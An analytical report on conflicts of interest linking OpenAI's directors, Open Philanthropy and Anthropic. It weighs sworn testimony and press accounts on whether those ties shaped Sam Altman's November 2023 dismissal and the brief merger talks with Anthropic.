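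It is reasonable to distinguish Quora from Inflection, xAI and Anthropic, which were building models to replace OpenAI's. Quora bought OpenAI's models and resold access to them, so it gained when they improved. But Poe also competed with ChatGPT for users, and knowing OpenAI's prices and release dates would have been valuable to Quora. D'Angelo also fits the wording of Section 8 more closely than anyone at Open Philanthropy, since he was an officer of Quora and a director of OpenAI. Whether the ban applied would have depended on Quora's sales from Poe and on the unsettled question about nonprofits. Musk's claim about interlocking directorates did not include D'Angelo.

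By these standards, Karnofsky's delay in leaving was fairly ordinary. OpenAI's board seems to have handled each case as it came up, and it let directors keep conflicts that a stricter board would have ended sooner. This makes special treatment because of Open Philanthropy's grant less likely, though it does little to excuse the board.

OpenAI did use recusal when a conflict concerned a single deal, as when it considered buying energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. According to Local News Matters, they disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis was still uneasy, because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale and the proposal was unlike anything the board had considered before. Directors may find it hard to reject a deal that they know would benefit their chief executive, even if he does not vote.

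### Each conflict and its remedy

The delay in the table runs from the start of each conflict to the remedy, unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Conflict | Remedy | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky supervised OpenAI while it employed his wife | No known recusal; she left in 2020 | About two years | Her OpenAI equity |
| Karnofsky was an OpenAI director while his wife built Anthropic | He resigned in autumn 2021 | Up to 11 months after OpenAI's staff learned of the departures | The marriage and equity in both companies |
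| Karnofsky oversaw AI grants while his wife was Anthropic's president | Leave in March 2023, loss of the co-chief executive post in July 2023, exit from the staff in April 2024 | About two years until the leave | His seat on the funder's board |
| Karnofsky sat on the funder's board while his wife ran Anthropic | He left between April 2024 and May 2025 | At least three years | No known formal post at the funder |
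| Karnofsky advised on AI standards and policy | Disclosure, and a role without control of grants | Disclosure from the start | The marriage and the equity |
| Karnofsky works at the company his wife helps to run | He reported to Kaplan when he joined | None | Her seniority over his manager |
| Muehlhauser led AI policy grants while on Anthropic's board | He resigned from the board in May 2024 | Unknown; he was a director by 2023 | No known tie to Anthropic |
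| Moskovitz funded AI policy work while owning Anthropic shares | He and Tuna moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 | About four years | The nonprofit's stake and his observer role |
| Hoffman co-founded a competitor while on OpenAI's board | He resigned in March 2023 at Altman's request | About a year | His seat on Microsoft's board |
| Zilis had children with Musk while on OpenAI's board | The board voted to let her stay; she resigned in March 2023 | About eight months from disclosure to resignation | Her ties to Musk |
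| D'Angelo ran a chatbot business while on OpenAI's board | Disclosure and an offer to resign | No resignation | The seat and the business |

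## Whether the ties affected decisions in OpenAI's November 2023 crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman from the board. Nearly all of the company's more than 700 employees threatened to quit, according to TechCentral, and Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

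Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism for the crisis, which he thought could have delayed benefits such as free doctors for everyone. Khosla had money at stake, and a shared philosophy is not a conflict of interest. A more specific suspicion is that directors with ties to Open Philanthropy removed Altman to help Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyers came close to suggesting this when they questioned Sutskever in 2025.

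### The four directors' ties

| Director | Ties to Open Philanthropy or its circle | Interests linked to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Former employee; worked at a Georgetown centre it funded; adviser to the Centre for the Governance of AI | None known |
| Tasha McCauley | Former trustee of the charity Effective Ventures; adviser to the Centre for the Governance of AI | None known |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director of Asana, Moskovitz's company; worked with Moskovitz at Facebook | His company, Quora, was a large customer and ran a rival chatbot service |
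| Ilya Sutskever | None known | Co-founder with a large shareholding |

Effective Ventures was the umbrella organisation for several effective altruist projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Zach Robinson, one of Anthropic's trustees, ran Effective Ventures' American sister charity. McCauley therefore belonged to the same small network as people with power at Anthropic, but none of the four directors is known to have owned shares in Anthropic or had a relative there.

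D'Angelo's tie was a seat on Asana's board, and Altman had a similar business tie as an investor in the company. The board seat is therefore poor evidence that D'Angelo would side with Anthropic against Altman.

Sutskever, the director with no known tie to the funder, seems to have done the most to bring about Altman's dismissal. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That became possible in 2023, after Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. He thought the request for it had most likely come from D'Angelo.

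Open Philanthropy's network may still have made the dismissal possible by affecting who was on the board. The dismissal needed four of the six directors' votes, and exactly four directors supported it. If Toner's seat, for which Karnofsky had probably recommended her, had gone to a friend of Altman's, the vote could have been a 3–3 tie. But this would not explain why Toner, or anyone else, wanted Altman gone.

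### Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner and two co-authors published a paper on costly signals, which governments and companies can use to show that they mean what they say about AI. CSET, Toner's centre at Georgetown, defines these signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if they fail to follow through. A public promise to test every model is one example, because a company that breaks it looks dishonest.

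One of the paper's three case studies covered how companies release large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to the paper, Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude until another company put out a similarly capable product. The paper argued that this showed Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have caused. The delay was a costly signal because Anthropic gave up time it could have used to win customers.

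The New York Times reported during the crisis that Altman had told colleagues by email that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He argued that criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic study of how the public can understand the intentions of those developing AI.

Altman's complaint was reasonable, because regulators could quote an OpenAI director's criticism of the company, and Toner could have left that passage to her co-authors or raised it with the board before publication. But her duty was to the nonprofit's mission of safe AI, not to ChatGPT's reputation, and a study of how AI companies behave would have been worse without the best-known release. She also appeared to have a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic,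 funded her centre, and she was praising Anthropic.

The paper is good evidence that Toner thought Anthropic had handled one release better than OpenAI had. It is weak evidence that she wanted to help Anthropic at OpenAI's expense, because someone secretly working for a competitor would be unwise to praise that competitor in print.

The argument over the paper then became one about Altman's honesty. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the Musk trial for The Verge, reported that Altman had told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign. That director, presumably McCauley, the only other woman on the board, said she had never suggested it. According to Hetzner, Toner said Altman had lied to other directors to push her out.

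This gave Toner a private motive unrelated to Anthropic, since she may have wanted Altman gone before he could force her out. That could not have been the whole explanation, because she and Altman had clashed frequently since she joined the board in 2021, according to Fortune (2023), and Toner has said that the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal when he tried to remove her.

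Sutskever's reaction also counts against the theory that the directors were favouring Anthropic. He remembered the article as praising Anthropic, thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. But he voted with her to dismiss Altman a few weeks later, so he evidently had reasons that did not depend on sharing her opinion of Anthropic.

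### The merger talks with Anthropic

In the weekend after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board discussed merging the company with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of the combined company. This is the best evidence for the theory that the ties affected the board's decisions.

Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call, probably on Saturday 18 November. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical problems.

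Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposed merger. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", that none of them opposed it, and that he remembered Toner as the most supportive. He did not definitely remember anyone arguing for it.

Marketing AI Institute wrote in its coverage of the deposition that Sutskever had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he had said he did not know who made the first approach. Toner quickly disputed the account on social media. According to Field and Lopatto, she said in testimony played at the 2026 trial that she had thought a merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

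Toner and Sutskever agreed that the board had discussed a merger and that Toner was open to it, but they disagreed about how keen she was. Sutskever was speaking almost two years later about a proposal he had hated, and may have remembered mild interest as enthusiasm. Toner had reason to play down her support, because by then critics were using it against her. Neither account establishes who called whom.

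The directors had an obvious reason to consider a merger, because OpenAI seemed to be collapsing. Its executives had told them the company would be destroyed if Altman did not come back. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of an AOL report on the trial, McCauley testified that Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, had second thoughts after employees revolted. Amodei was a natural candidate for the job because he had helped to run OpenAI's research until 2020, and McCauley and D'Angelo had been on the board while he was there.

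After Amodei declined, the directors approached Nat Friedman, who had run the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*. They then chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. This looks like a hurried search for a chief executive. If the directors had dismissed Altman to give OpenAI to Anthropic, they would probably have arranged it beforehand, but there is no public evidence that they contacted Anthropic before the dismissal.

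Their ties may still have affected whom they thought of first. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which Amodei once advised, so she could have found it easier to trust him than to trust a stranger. A board without those connections might have called Friedman first, or been warier of handing OpenAI to a direct competitor.

The funder's ties to Anthropic would also have created conflicts of interest if the merger talks had become serious. Karnofsky's household and Moskovitz would have had money at stake, and Muehlhauser, as an Anthropic director, would normally have had to vote on the merger. There is no known testimony that any of the three men took part in the discussions.

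Sutskever called the talks extremely brief and said the proposal had failed because of practical obstacles raised by Anthropic, though he did not know what they were. Marketing AI Institute thought they probably involved the companies' agreements with investors, which is plausible because Anthropic had taken money from Google and Amazon, while OpenAI depended on their competitor Microsoft. According to The Decoder, Amodei turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. These explanations may both be true, and in either case Anthropic turned down control of its largest competitor.

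Sutskever testified that the executives warned that weekend that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, he said, answered that it would be consistent. Critics could also hold this remark against her, because Anthropic would have gained a great deal from OpenAI's collapse. But her answer also fits the merge-and-assist clause of OpenAI's charter, which put the mission ahead of the company. Sutskever, who wanted to save OpenAI, agreed that its destruction could be consistent with the mission in extreme cases, though not in this one.

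### What the directors said under oath

The directors said they removed Altman because they could no longer believe him. McCauley, who had been on the board since November 2018, testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to Local News Matters, she said that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior staff had raised concerns.

Toner testified that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to the Daily Journal. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", Lopatto (2026) reported. Field and Lopatto wrote that Altman was dismissed mainly because he had not been entirely candid about his interests in an OpenAI fund that invested in start-ups.

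McCauley and Toner had reason to give an honourable explanation, since critics had accused them of nearly destroying the company. But people with no known ties to Open Philanthropy described Altman in similar terms. Murati, who was not a director, testified that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

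Sutskever also stood to lose a lot if OpenAI was damaged. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put his stake at about $5 billion in November 2025. It was worth less at the time of the vote, but he would still have been risking a fortune. He later regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to bring Altman back, though he still defended his reasons for it.

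One complaint in Sutskever's memo fits badly with a plot to help Anthropic. Under a heading about setting people against each other, he criticized how Altman had handled Dario Amodei, who went on to run Anthropic, when Amodei still worked at OpenAI. Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman would neither agree nor refuse. Overall, Sutskever felt that the demands were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

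The memo is much better evidence of what the directors believed than of what Altman had done. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check several of her claims with the people involved. He accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review, but admitted in his deposition that he knew of this only second-hand. Toner confirmed that the directors had not heard Altman's side before dismissing him. Sutskever thought the directors had rushed the process, lacked experience and received poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

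A careless process leaves more room for bias, and directors who already thought Anthropic was the more responsible company might have been quicker to believe the worst about Altman. They might also have taken dishonesty more seriously because they thought advanced AI was very dangerous. McCauley testified that the board had growing doubts about its oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety. But the two were hard to separate for somebody with her beliefs, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot tell whether the company's products are safe.

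That would be an influence of shared beliefs, which the directors were entitled to hold. Most of them had joined a nonprofit whose mission was safe AI, so it would be strange to call their concern about safety a conflict of interest.

### The outside review

After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and it published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their rights, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

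WilmerHale also found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. This finding fits Sutskever's testimony that he did not expect employees to feel strongly either way, and it undermines the idea that the directors planned to cause a collapse that could benefit Anthropic.

The review is useful because the client had little reason to protect the directors who had left. Altman was chief executive again, and a finding that Toner or McCauley had acted for a competitor would have helped him. But D'Angelo, one of the four who voted to dismiss him, was still on the board, and OpenAI published only a summary of the report. The summary does not discuss Open Philanthropy or the merger talks, so it is unclear how closely the lawyers looked at either.

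OpenAI's lawyers had another chance to produce evidence of a plot during Musk's lawsuit, when they questioned Sutskever about the directors' ties and the merger. No public message shows a director proposing to dismiss Altman to help Anthropic, or anyone at Open Philanthropy asking for it. Private calls could have left no record, but the theory requires such a conversation, or at least a director who acted on that motive alone. Sworn testimony from three of the four directors and from Murati supports the other explanation, that the directors had lost trust in Altman.
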